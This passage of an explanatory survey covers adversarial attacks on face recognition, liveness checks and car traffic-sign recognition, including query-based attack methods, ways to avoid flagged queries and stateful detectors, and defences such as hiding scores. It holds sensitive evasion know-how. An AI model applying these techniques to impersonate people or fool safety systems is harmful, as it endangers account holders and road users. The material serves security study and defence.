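A public collection of altered photographs, all computed on other models, also fooled face recognition services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, according to *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022). The paper also describes a filter that neutralises the alterations before the photograph reaches the service. The filter raised accuracy on all four services without any change to their models, but an attacker who knew about such a filter could try to account for it when computing the alterations. In both studies the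 services received image files, so the results apply more to photo cloaking and injection attacks than to someone standing in front of a camera.

Impersonation of a chosen person is where flat patterns do worst on products. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, compared four ways of covering an attacker's eyes and nose, first in simulation with 400 pairs of attacker and victim. They computed everything on ArcFace, then tested three other research models at their usual thresholds and one commercial service, which was Amazon, Face++ or Tencent. (The team withheld which.)

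| Covering for the eyes and nose | Success on three unseen research models | Success on the commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pattern | 49% to 67% | 11% |
| Flat pattern, averaged over many views | 74% to 88% | 36% |
| Shaped piece, adjusted point by point | 78% to 86% | 75% |
| Shaped piece, adjusted through a model of human faces | 82% to 95% | 87% |

Testing flat patterns only on research models would have overestimated their success on this service by a factor of two to six. The success rate of the shaped pieces fell far less. In the most successful version, the computer designs the piece by adjusting 224 numbers that describe shape, expression and skin texture in a statistical model of human faces, so the result always resembles part of a real face. Because the computer cannot move each point of the surface freely, it is less likely to produce a pattern that exploits the quirks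 of one surrogate.

The search also starts from the victim's features. In a related comparison, the attack succeeded against the commercial service 45% of the time when the search started from random noise and 85% when it started from the victim's face. Much of the effect may therefore come from resemblance to the victim rather than from the computed pattern. The main experiments didn't test an unaltered copy of the victim's eyes and nose, which would have separated the two effects. Changing models might stop a pattern that relies on the old model's quirks, but it is less likely to stop an attack based on resemblance, because any good face model will respond to a likeness.

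The team then 3D-printed the pieces for 50 attacker-victim pairs and pasted them onto the attackers' faces. On the three commercial services, average similarity to the victim rose from 8–24 points to 75–84. These averages don't show how often the attack would succeed, and at a threshold of 80, some of them would be above it and others below.

### Liveness checks

In *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns* (2021), researchers projected volunteers' faces onto a three-dimensional head, and Face++ and Amazon accepted over 90% of these fakes as genuine. Microsoft's service was somewhat stricter, mainly at wide angles. Liveness checks, also called anti-spoofing, are meant to stop such fakes.

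*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024) describes AdvColor, an attack on the anti-spoofing check. The attacker holds up a printed photograph of the victim under coloured light. The light has to alter the picture enough for the anti-spoofing model to accept it as a live face, but leave the face recognisable to the model that matches faces. The researchers tuned the colours by querying the target. Against research models, 96% of attempts passed the anti-spoofing stage and 88% passed the whole pipeline.

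The researchers used random colours against two commercial anti-spoofing models, and only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs passed. They switched to commercial models and dropped the tuning at the same time, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the low pass rates. Even a 3.2% pass rate is not negligible if a product allows unlimited attempts. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 48%. Real attempts with the same photograph are probably not independent, which would lower that figure.

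Some products add depth or infrared sensors. A depth camera detects that a photograph is flat, and printed paper looks different from skin in infrared. Yang and colleagues therefore gave their pieces a realistic shape. Of the 50 attackers who wore them, 41 to 48 passed each of four commercial anti-spoofing services, from FaceID, SenseID, Tencent and Aliyun. The wearer is a live person with most of their face uncovered, so these services have much less to detect than with a photograph.

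Near-infrared face recognition works in the dark and despite makeup, but it has its own weaknesses. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) designed a patch to attack it using ink that absorbs infrared light. They assume black-box access.

Tremoço and colleagues note that NIST's large-scale evaluations of face recognition include detection of presentation attacks, such as masks and photographs, but do not explicitly address adversarial machine learning. A vendor's product could therefore do well in these tests without anyone knowing how it handles a computed adversarial pattern.

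### Phones and access control

Unlike most researchers, Yang and colleagues tested complete products, which combine the matcher, the liveness check and the sensors. By their count, only one of seven earlier physical attacks on face recognition had been tested against a commercial defence, and none in more than 30 physical trials. They enrolled victims on two popular phones and two automated access control systems, none of which they named, and had attackers try to pass as the victims.

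| Product | Successful impersonations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | 23 of 50 | 32% to 61% |
| S-2 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| S-3 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| S-4 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals, calculated here from the published counts, are too wide to rank the products. But even the lowest count is alarming, because if a device wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, the chance that at least one of ten ordinary impostors gets in is only about 0.1%. The attack is laborious because each piece is made for one attacker and one victim, although an ordinary photograph of each is enough to compute it.

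Attacks succeeded less often on the complete products than on the anti-spoofing services alone, where at least 82% passed. The matcher may have rejected some attackers, or the extra sensors may have caught them. The tests involved different companies' software, so the counts aren't enough to tell which.

Some of these researchers worked at RealAI, a Chinese company that tested patterned glasses on phones in 2021. That test is now mainly of historical interest because the 2023 study reports success and failure counts for each device and uses shaped pieces that get past depth and infrared sensors, which easily detect flat patterns.

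### How the operator's threshold changes the result

A product's false match rate covers only ordinary strangers, not attackers with a computed pattern. Suppose similarity scores follow bell curves with these invented averages: 0.05 for strangers, 0.45 for impersonators against their victim, 0.30 for dodgers against their own entry, and 0.75 for honest users. Let the standard deviation be 0.12 for honest users and 0.10 for everybody else.

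| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Honest users rejected | Impersonation succeeds | Dodging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 in 740 | 0.04% | 84% | 69% |
| 0.45 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.6% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.55 | 1 in 3.5 million | 4.8% | 16% | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, the false match rate falls by a factor of nearly 5,000, but impersonation becomes only about five times less likely. An operator can accurately quote a rate of one in 3.5 million for strangers, but that rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. The stricter threshold still helps a bank, though it also turns away about one honest customer in 20. For a police watchlist, the same change makes it easier to avoid recognition.

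The size of the database also matters when an attacker is willing to pass as anyone in it. At a false match rate of 1 in 740, an unaltered face has about a 74% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 enrolled people. At 1 in 32,000, the chance is about 3%. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that, with the laser on, all 15 of their attackers could pass as at least one person in a database of 1,000. Judging how much the laser contributed would require knowing how many people the same attackers matched with it off.

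### Deployments without a public test

None of these studies tested a computed pattern against a bank's full identity check, which includes document comparison, a limit on attempts and human review, or at a border gate, where a 3D-printed nose would also have to fool a nearby officer. The tests on cooperative attackers at close range are also weak evidence of how attacks would work against live police cameras, which capture faces from above, at a distance and often for only a second or two.

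There is also a gap in the evidence on investigative searches. Hussain and colleagues counted only the top result from a gallery of 500, but an investigator may search millions of faces and look well down the list of results.

Phones have at least had a public test, but its results become less useful as new models come out. Yang and colleagues withheld the product names, so buyers cannot check whether a particular phone was affected, and outside researchers cannot test whether its maker has since fixed the flaw.

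## What an attacker can do by querying a system from outside

An attacker who can submit images to the target system and see the results doesn't need a surrogate model, because they can use each result to improve the next attempt. Their success depends mainly on what the system returns and how many attempts it allows.

### Following a score uphill

Suppose Alice wants to match Bob's entry, and the service returns a similarity score for every picture she submits. She can't compute the gradient, but she can measure a slope. She adds a faint random pattern to her picture and notes the score, then subtracts the same pattern from the original picture and notes that score. She then changes the original toward whichever version scored higher, making a bigger change when the difference between the scores is bigger.

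Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, use this method on research face models. Each step is

new c = c + η · n · (s₊ − s₋) / (2σ) · u

where c is the list of n numbers that describes the current picture, u is the random pattern, σ is its strength, and s₊ and s₋ are the scores with the pattern added and subtracted. The constant η sets the size of the step.

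A single random pattern is a poor guide to the gradient, because almost every direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient. For an image with n values, the typical cosine between the two is about 1/√n, or 0.005 for a small colour picture of a face with 37,632 values. Over thousands of steps, the small gains add up while the movements at right angles to the gradient mostly cancel.

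Searching a smaller space takes far fewer queries. Razzhigaev and colleagues described each face with 1,024 numbers, which set the strengths of "eigenfaces", the patterns that capture the main ways faces differ. This raises the typical cosine to about 0.03. Since the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to n, the search should need about 37 times fewer queries, as long as the smaller space still contains good enough pictures.

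The team used the method to reconstruct an enrolled person's face, starting from an average face. Each reconstruction took about 40,000 queries according to the paper's description of the method, though the paper gives 20,000 elsewhere. The researchers then took a standard photograph-matching test and replaced one picture in each matching pair with a reconstruction. ArcFace, which had supplied the scores used for reconstruction, was right on 99.78% of pairs, compared with 99.83% with real photographs. The accuracy of FaceNet, which had not been used for reconstruction, fell from 99.18% to 92.23%, so part of each reconstruction was probably specific to ArcFace. A service that returns exact scores can therefore reveal what an enrolled person looks like, even if it never releases a photograph.

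Other score-based attacks don't estimate a slope. The forehead patch in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* came from a simpler search that tried 32 random blobs in each round and kept the best. The search took about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, and the first few thousand produced much of the final success rate.

### Finding the boundary from yes or no

If a system returns only a decision, two nearly identical pictures usually get the same answer, so an attacker learns nothing about the slope by comparing them. A slight change can flip the answer only near the model's decision boundary, which is why a decision-based attack has to find that boundary first.

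Suppose Alice wants a photograph that still looks like her but doesn't match her own entry. She starts with her real photograph, which matches, and a stranger's, which doesn't, and submits an even blend of the two. If the blend doesn't match, the boundary lies between it and her own photograph, so she next tries a blend that is three-quarters Alice. If it does match, she tries one that is a quarter Alice. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the photographs.

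The picture at that point is likely to resemble a double exposure. Alice now has to move along the boundary to a place closer to her real photograph. HopSkipJump, one of the more efficient attacks of this kind, adds many faint random patterns r₁ to r_m to the boundary picture and checks which side of the boundary each result falls on. It then computes

direction = (z₁·r₁ + z₂·r₂ + … + z_m·r_m) / m

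where z is +1 for a pattern that prevented the match and −1 for one that didn't. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the region where Alice isn't recognised. She takes a step in that direction, then runs another binary search from the new point back towards her real photograph. Because she now approaches from a better angle, she usually meets the boundary closer to home. She repeats the cycle until the remaining change is small.

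The older Boundary Attack takes a random step sideways and a small step towards the original picture, without estimating a direction, and keeps the result if the system still gives the wanted answer. RayS, a later method, changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to decide which values go up and which go down. It reverses the direction of change for whole blocks of pixels and uses one query to check whether each reversal brings the boundary closer.

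All of these attacks need a starting picture that already produces the result the attacker wants. For dodging, any stranger's face will do. For impersonation, the obvious starting picture is a photograph of the victim, but an attacker who can submit that to a login page has already passed the face match. Further queries are useful only if another check, such as a human reviewer, would reject a picture that plainly shows the victim.

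### From 100,000 queries to a few hundred

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. The researchers ran it and several successors on a standard image classifier with everyday photographs. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach an alteration of a set size. A query counts as flagged if it still received the label the attacker was trying to avoid.

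| Attack | What the size limit measures | Median queries | Of which flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Overall change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change to any value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

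For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the usual input size for this classifier, the limit on overall change is about 7 brightness levels per value. The limit on the largest change was 8 levels out of 255. These are different goals, so the fair comparison for RayS is HopSkipJump's 3,591 queries, about 11 times as many as RayS needed.

Much of the drop from 100,000 queries probably comes from an easier goal and better settings. The Boundary Attack itself reached the goal in this test after 4,555 queries, and HopSkipJump cut that number by a factor of only 2.6.

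The figures also come from tests that favour the attacker. Any wrong label counted as a success, which resembles dodging more than impersonation. The attacker submitted image files directly, with no printer or camera in between. The table shows medians, so half of the photographs needed more queries than the number listed.

### The price of a flagged query

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of cost. A social media site lets a user upload thousands of holiday pictures, but may suspend the account after a few forbidden ones. They propose

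cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system classes as bad, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra penalty for a flagged one.

In every row of the table, at least half of the queries were flagged, because the attacks' binary searches and random tests around the boundary both put about half of their queries on the side that gets flagged. Meta's published rules suspend posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while a single album can hold 1,000 photographs. From such rules, the researchers estimate that one flagged query hinders an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. Even at the lower figure, penalties account for 99.8% of the total burden of the 1,752-query HopSkipJump attack.

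In face recognition, which queries get flagged depends on the attacker's goal. When an impostor tries to log in to a bank account, the system flags failed matches, and a few of them may lock the account. When someone on a watchlist tests a disguise, the system flags a successful match and alerts the people they are trying to avoid.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. To find the boundary, they can start at the safe end and move towards the original picture in small steps, stopping at the first flagged answer. This is the same as the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when there are very few eggs to break. For a boundary located to within a thousandth of the interval, the options are as follows:

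| Search | Queries needed | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 10 | About 5 |
| Coarse steps, then fine steps | Up to about 63 | 2 |
| Fine steps only | Up to 1,000 | 1 |

With searches of this kind, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the flagged queries in RayS by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, but the attack needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. The tradeoff was much worse for attacks that limit the overall change. The best version reduced flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 but needed hundreds of times as many queries overall, which the researchers consider probably impractical.

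They also tested RayS on a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 photographs. The standard version needed a median of 172 flagged queries out of 225, and the modified one needed 79 out of 311. If a platform suspended each account after seven violations, an attacker would need 25 accounts with the standard version and 12 with the modified one. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels and were visible. The filter was harder to evade than the research models, probably because it accepts only whole brightness levels, which rules out the very fine adjustments that work in a laboratory.

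*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) objects that this approach gives almost no weight to ordinary queries. X, for example, allows each account 2,400 posts a day. If the site suspends an account after ten violations, 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But a stealthy attack can make a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones, which would use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts.

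An attacker can adjust the search to how much worse a flagged query is than an ordinary one. If it is r times as bad, the attacker tests a point 1/(r + 1) of the way from the safe end of the search range to the flagged end. With r at 1 this is a binary search, and with r at 9 the first test is a tenth of the way along. The attacker can also shift the random test points slightly into the safe region, so that fewer are flagged, and give the rarer flagged answers more weight when averaging the results.

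With r at 1,000, an ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the search by Salmani and colleagues. For whole attacks, they report improvements of up to 40% in some settings. Those improvements would matter to someone paying for hundreds of accounts, but they make little difference against a device that locks after a few failures.

### Cloud services and locked devices

Commercial face services limit how fast a customer can send queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* gives limits of 20 a minute on Microsoft's free tier and 10 a second by default on its paid tiers. It puts Face++ at roughly 3 a second on commercial plans, and Amazon at between 25 and 100 a second for operations on images. The paper calls these ceilings tight, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise:

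| Rate | Time for 328 queries | Time for 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a minute | 16 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 a second | 1 minute 49 seconds | 56 minutes |
| 10 a second | 33 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 25 a second | 13 seconds | 7 minutes |

An attacker could therefore run a search as long as the one that produced the forehead patch overnight on a free account, or in minutes on a paid one. These rate limits restrict how fast a customer can send queries but not how many, and they mainly stop one customer from overloading the service. A cap on the total number of comparisons against any one face would be a much stronger defence.

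A phone, a border gate or a car is far harder to query because none of them shows the attacker a score. A phone requires a passcode after a few failed attempts, and a traveller who keeps failing at a gate is soon sent to an officer. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish between at most 32 possibilities, while the attack that needed the fewest queries in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues took a median of 328. An outsider can't see which signs a car has detected and has to infer this from how it drives.

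Working through a camera also makes the attack harder, because a printed pattern looks slightly different each time someone holds it up. A pattern near the decision boundary may match on one attempt and fail on the next, and a few wrong answers can make a binary search settle on the wrong point.

Debenedetti and colleagues nevertheless list phones and driving systems as possible targets for decision-based attacks, because an attacker can get physical access to the device. Someone who owns the device can reset it after each lockout. But 10,000 attempts at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, not counting the time to print each pattern. It would usually be easier to query a cloud service or one's own model and bring only the finished result to the device.

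### A matching face from 100 comparisons

Kim and colleagues found a way to attack commercial face matching with few queries and no trial and error. Their attack generates a new face, whereas most attacks alter an existing photograph. The new face looks clearly different from the target person, and can be of the other sex, but the system accepts it as the same person.

The method relies on the geometry of embeddings. Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, so each face can be treated as a point on the surface of a sphere. This sphere has d dimensions, often 512, instead of the usual three. Kim and colleagues conjecture that faces that share an attribute, such as being male, include nearly all of a smaller sphere with k dimensions, which lies on the large one as the equator lies on a globe.

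Just as every point on a globe has a nearest point on the equator, a woman's embedding has a nearest point on the male sphere. That point corresponds to the man's face on that sphere most similar to hers. The attack works if the similarity between the two faces exceeds the match threshold.

The expected similarity follows from a short calculation. Scale the woman's embedding to length 1, so that the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. If it points in a random direction, each square averages 1/d. Moving to the nearest point on the smaller sphere keeps k of these coordinates and discards the rest, so

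average of similarity² = k / d, and typical similarity ≈ √(k / d)

With k at 100 and d at 512, the typical similarity is about 0.44, which is above the usual research threshold of about 0.34, so the generated man would match the woman. Two unrelated random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04, positive or negative. An attacker needs k to be at least d times the square of the threshold. With d at 512, that is 60 for a threshold of 0.34 and 128 for a threshold of 0.5.

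The distance formula has been proved mathematically, but the smaller spheres have only been observed. The researchers took the main directions in which faces with a given attribute vary, combined them in different proportions, and used a separate model to turn the results into pictures. The faces generally kept the attribute when it was sex or race, but did so less consistently when it was being a young child or wearing a hat.

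An attacker who can't see the target system's embeddings can still find the nearest point, because a similarity score between two faces is also a coordinate. The attacker prepares reference faces that span the smaller sphere (100 in this study), and the system's scores between the victim's photograph and each reference face give the victim's position. No comparison depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can choose all 100 in advance, and the researchers describe them as a single query containing 100 faces.

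Besides these 100 comparisons, the attacker needs the target system's score for every pair of reference faces. The reference faces are not exactly at right angles to one another, so their scores overlap, and the attacker uses the pairwise scores to correct for this. Kim and colleagues count k² such scores, or 10,000. Since the order of the faces shouldn't matter and a face always matches itself, 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 distinct pairs are enough. The attacker can reuse these scores for every later victim, so the first face takes 5,050 comparisons and each further one takes 100. At 10 comparisons a second, the 4,950 preparatory comparisons would take a little over eight minutes.

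The team tested the method on Amazon's face comparison service. It counted an attempt as a success if the service matched the generated face to the target person and Amazon's attribute classifier labeled the face as the intended sex. The ranges below cover different sets of photographs, target attributes and image-generating models.

| Method | Success at the default threshold of 0.8 | Success at 0.99 |
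|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons, corrected with the pairwise scores | 66.6% to 93.9% | 0% to 13.7% |
| 100 comparisons without the correction | 24.4% to 71.8% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Face computed without querying Amazon | 0% to 48.0% | 0% to 7.1% |

The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 93%, which is the highest across eight settings. At the 0.99 threshold, which the paper says Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the attack failed at least 86% of the time in this test. A smaller comparison using photographs of 500 celebrities gave higher success rates of 92.0% to 99.2% at the default threshold and 8.6% to 41.0% at 0.99. The attack therefore succeeds much less often at the stricter threshold, but how much less depends on whose photographs the attacker uses.

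Queries helped most with faces unlike those in the usual training data. Faces computed without queries matched 24% to 48% of the time on a standard collection of mostly white people, but almost never on a collection in which more than three-quarters of the people are not white. Separately trained models seem to differ more in how they score kinds of people who are rare in their training data, so a surrogate predicts the target's scores poorly, and querying the target provides the missing information.

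Despite these rates, the attack's practical benefit is limited. In the experiments, the attacker already has a photograph of the target, and submitting it would produce a match more reliably than submitting any generated face. A generated face becomes useful when people will also look at the submitted picture.

Dating profiles are one such case. The researchers used selfies to generate faces that looked like different people but that face recognition matched to their own. They posted these as profile pictures on Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, then completed each app's live face verification as themselves and received verification badges. The liveness checks found nothing wrong because a real person was in front of an ordinary camera. Only the profile picture was false, and the badge marked it as genuine to other users.

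Kim and colleagues tested the method on complete products, and they point out that romance scammers could use it. Scammers would not have to get a false video past the camera, which is a real advantage over the face swaps that criminals already use. But the trial used only the researchers' own faces, and the paper gives no number of attempts or failures, so the trial shows that the method can work on such apps but not how often. The paper also describes the attack as only "partially effective" on Tinder, which, unlike the other two apps, is not publicly known to use Amazon's service.

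### Hiding the score

The most direct defence against all score-based attacks is to return only a decision. An attacker could still query the system, but would need more queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tested NES, a well-known score-based attack, on a classifier that returned only labels. To replace each missing score, the attack by default submitted 50 slightly different pictures and counted how many received the wanted label. It needed about 325,000 queries per small image on average.

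Kim and colleagues suggest that hiding scores might conflict with European rules giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. This is debatable, because a precise score explains little to someone the system has rejected. A company could state which photograph failed and the grounds for appeal without revealing the exact score.

They also propose adding random noise to the scores, but report no test of it. A rough geometric estimate for the idealised case with 100 reference faces suggests that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would lower the expected similarity only from 0.44 to 0.43, while noise of 0.05 would lower it to 0.29, below the threshold of 0.34. But if the service draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can average four repeats of every comparison, which halves the noise and brings the similarity back up to 0.38, above the threshold. Noise therefore works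 best together with a limit on the number of queries. A product that makes its own decisions could also compare the exact score with the threshold and add noise only to the number it displays, so the noise would not make matching less accurate for honest users.

Raising the threshold on an existing model would turn away some honest users, so Kim and colleagues trained a new model designed for a higher threshold, about 0.3 instead of 0.2. Generated faces had matched the targets in 97% to 100% of attempts on two ordinary research models, but in only 3% to 16% on the new one. The higher threshold can't be the main reason for the drop, because 100 reference faces should be enough for any threshold up to 0.44. More likely, the unusual training made the new model's scores a poor fit for the attacker's own model. If so, the protection might weaken once attackers trained a similar model themselves.

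Models built to resist ordinary adversarial examples had mixed results against the attack. One had a mathematical guarantee against small alterations, but the attack still succeeded 76% to 91% of the time because it generates a new face instead of slightly altering an existing one. The attack failed completely on four adversarially trained models. However, at a threshold that accepted one stranger in 1,000, those models recognised the right person only 13% to 52% of the time, which makes them too unreliable for unlocking a phone.

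### Watching for repeated, similar queries

A defender can also look for long runs of nearly identical queries. Chen and colleagues call this stateful detection because the system stores earlier queries instead of checking each picture in isolation.

The detector uses a small neural network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The lists take up less storage than the pictures, and an attacker can't escape detection simply by rotating a picture or making it a little brighter. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a set limit, the detector reports an attack and the operator cancels the account.

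Chen and colleagues tested this on a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel images. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to succeed and triggered 288 detections, while NES triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and can start afresh after each alarm, so it was catching the attacks almost as early as its design allows. An attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one image.

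The researchers set the limit so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise a false alarm. A service that handles a million queries a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that a real operator may need a lower rate. They also estimated this rate from a stream of unrelated pictures, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that harmless queries can also resemble one another, such as successive stills from a security camera.

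Detecting an attack by looking for similar queries is particularly hard in face recognition, where legitimate queries are also similar. A customer who logs in to a bank from the same kitchen every morning submits hundreds of similar photographs a year. An operator would have to look for images that match more closely than live photographs do. Two live photographs taken a second apart differ in pose and random sensor noise, whereas two attack queries are often the same file with a different faint pattern added.

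*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* also describes a detector that examines the model's answers instead of the images. It flags accounts that submit many images for which the two most likely labels are almost equally probable, because decision-based attacks mostly submit images of this kind. The equivalent for a face match would be a long run of scores just above and just below the threshold. An honest user with a new beard might produce a few such scores but is unlikely to produce hundreds.

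When Chen and colleagues modified NES to avoid their detector, the modified attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average. Researchers have since evaded some other detectors of this type.

The method of Kim and colleagues would also be hard to detect this way, because its 100 reference faces all look different rather than being slightly altered copies. The victim's photograph appears in every comparison, but so does a visitor's when an employer checks it against a list of 100 staff. The preparation might be easier to notice, because few honest customers have reason to compare every possible pair among 100 faces. However, an attacker has to do this only once for each target system, so an operator who misses it may not get another chance to detect the attack.

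## Whether altered traffic signs fool production cars

Outsiders cannot see the scores a production car's recognition system computes, so most researchers who attack these cars compute a pattern on research models and hope it also works on the car. Their results range from complete failure to success on every run.

### Early tests

Tencent Keen Security Lab was one of the first teams to attack a production car. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the team broke into the driver-assistance computer of a Tesla Model S 75 (Autopilot hardware 2.5, software 2018.6.1). It could then feed pictures to the car's neural networks and read scores that the car never displays, so it did not need to rely on transfer. Each trial took at least a second, which was too slow for methods that estimate a gradient. The team instead used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of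 candidate patterns (50 here) moves step by step towards the best ones found so far.

The first target was a network that turns on the wipers when a camera image looks wet. Adding barely visible noise to an injected image raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also tested a pattern through the camera by displaying it on a television in front of the car, and this had the same effect as water on the windscreen. Tesla replied that drivers would not face this situation and that it was not a safety issue.

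The team then tried to make the car miss a real lane line and follow a false one. Hiding a line took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered ones. That training may also have made false lines easier to create. When the team put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, the car treated them as a continuation of its lane and steered towards the oncoming lane. The stickers required no access to the car's computer, but the report gives no success rate.

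In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published in full, Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be prepared to do so. That fairly describes a Level 2 system, but the argument relies on the driver to correct the error, and Tesla did not dispute that the software made it.

A year later, the security company McAfee tested altered speed limit signs on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, and reported the results in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Its researchers designed stickers for the signs using their own classifier, which viewed signs through a webcam. Both cars used a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The stickers made the system read a 35 mph sign as 85, and it still read 85 when the researchers had reduced them to a short strip of black tape across the 3. Many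 people who saw the taped sign did not realise that it was altered.

The researchers found the tape by simplifying a computed attack, but the final version needed no computation, as the sceptics would expect.

With the first version of Tesla's cruise control that used sign readings, the misreading also made the car begin to accelerate towards 85 mph, but only when the driver switched the system on in a particular way. The test driver braked well before the car reached that speed, so it never gained the full 50 mph in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). According to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists.

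McAfee had reported its findings to Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019. Both thanked the researchers, but neither announced a plan to fix the cameras already in use. Mobileye said that its newer versions handled such cases, and a very limited test by McAfee on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera found no error. Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read traffic signs at all.

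In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) used YOLO v5, a public object detector, to compute patterns for altering traffic signs. They filmed the printed signs from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h, and a pattern meant to hide the sign fooled the detector in 96% of frames. They then drove an unnamed 2021 car model past an altered speed limit sign. The car, which displays a limit only after passing the sign, did not show the correct limit with either the hiding pattern or one meant to make the car misread the sign.

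### Thirty combinations on four cars

These early tests each covered one or two car models, and the choice of model may have determined the result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars, which they call C1 to C4. They say the four are among five popular models from 2023 and 2024, which they list. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

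The team chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. RP2 adapts the original stop sign stickers to object detectors, SIB is named after the paper *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE is the attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the code was public, so the researchers rebuilt all three attacks. They computed each one on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which served as surrogates.

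The team tested three attacks with two surrogates on five pairings of a car and a type of sign it recognises, for 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
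|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

The last three columns count combinations that worked. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three, a success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were on C2's stop sign function, where the team computed RP2 on Faster R-CNN and SIB on YOLO v5. Each attack failed there when the team computed it on the other model. FTE had by far the highest published transfer rate but never worked, so success on research models was a poor guide to success on these cars.

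Earlier papers generally reported model-level success as a share of video frames, whereas this test counted whole drives, so 6.67% and 51.6% are not fully comparable.

Three runs is also a small number, since an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three one time in eight. But none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result. If just five of them had a true success rate of 50%, the chance that each would give either three successes or three failures is about 0.1%. The results therefore seem fairly repeatable under those conditions. More runs on the same roof would probably have added less than tests in other weather, at other speeds or on other cars.

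Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because they counted every car sold by all five brands, including one they did not test, and assumed that a brand's other models use the same software.

A low average success rate also does not protect the owner of a vulnerable car. Two of the six stop sign attacks on C2 worked every time, and an attacker targeting that model could rent one, try several patterns and keep the one that works. The risk differs between manufacturers, and only C2's has a demonstrated problem to fix.

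### How a car remembers a sign

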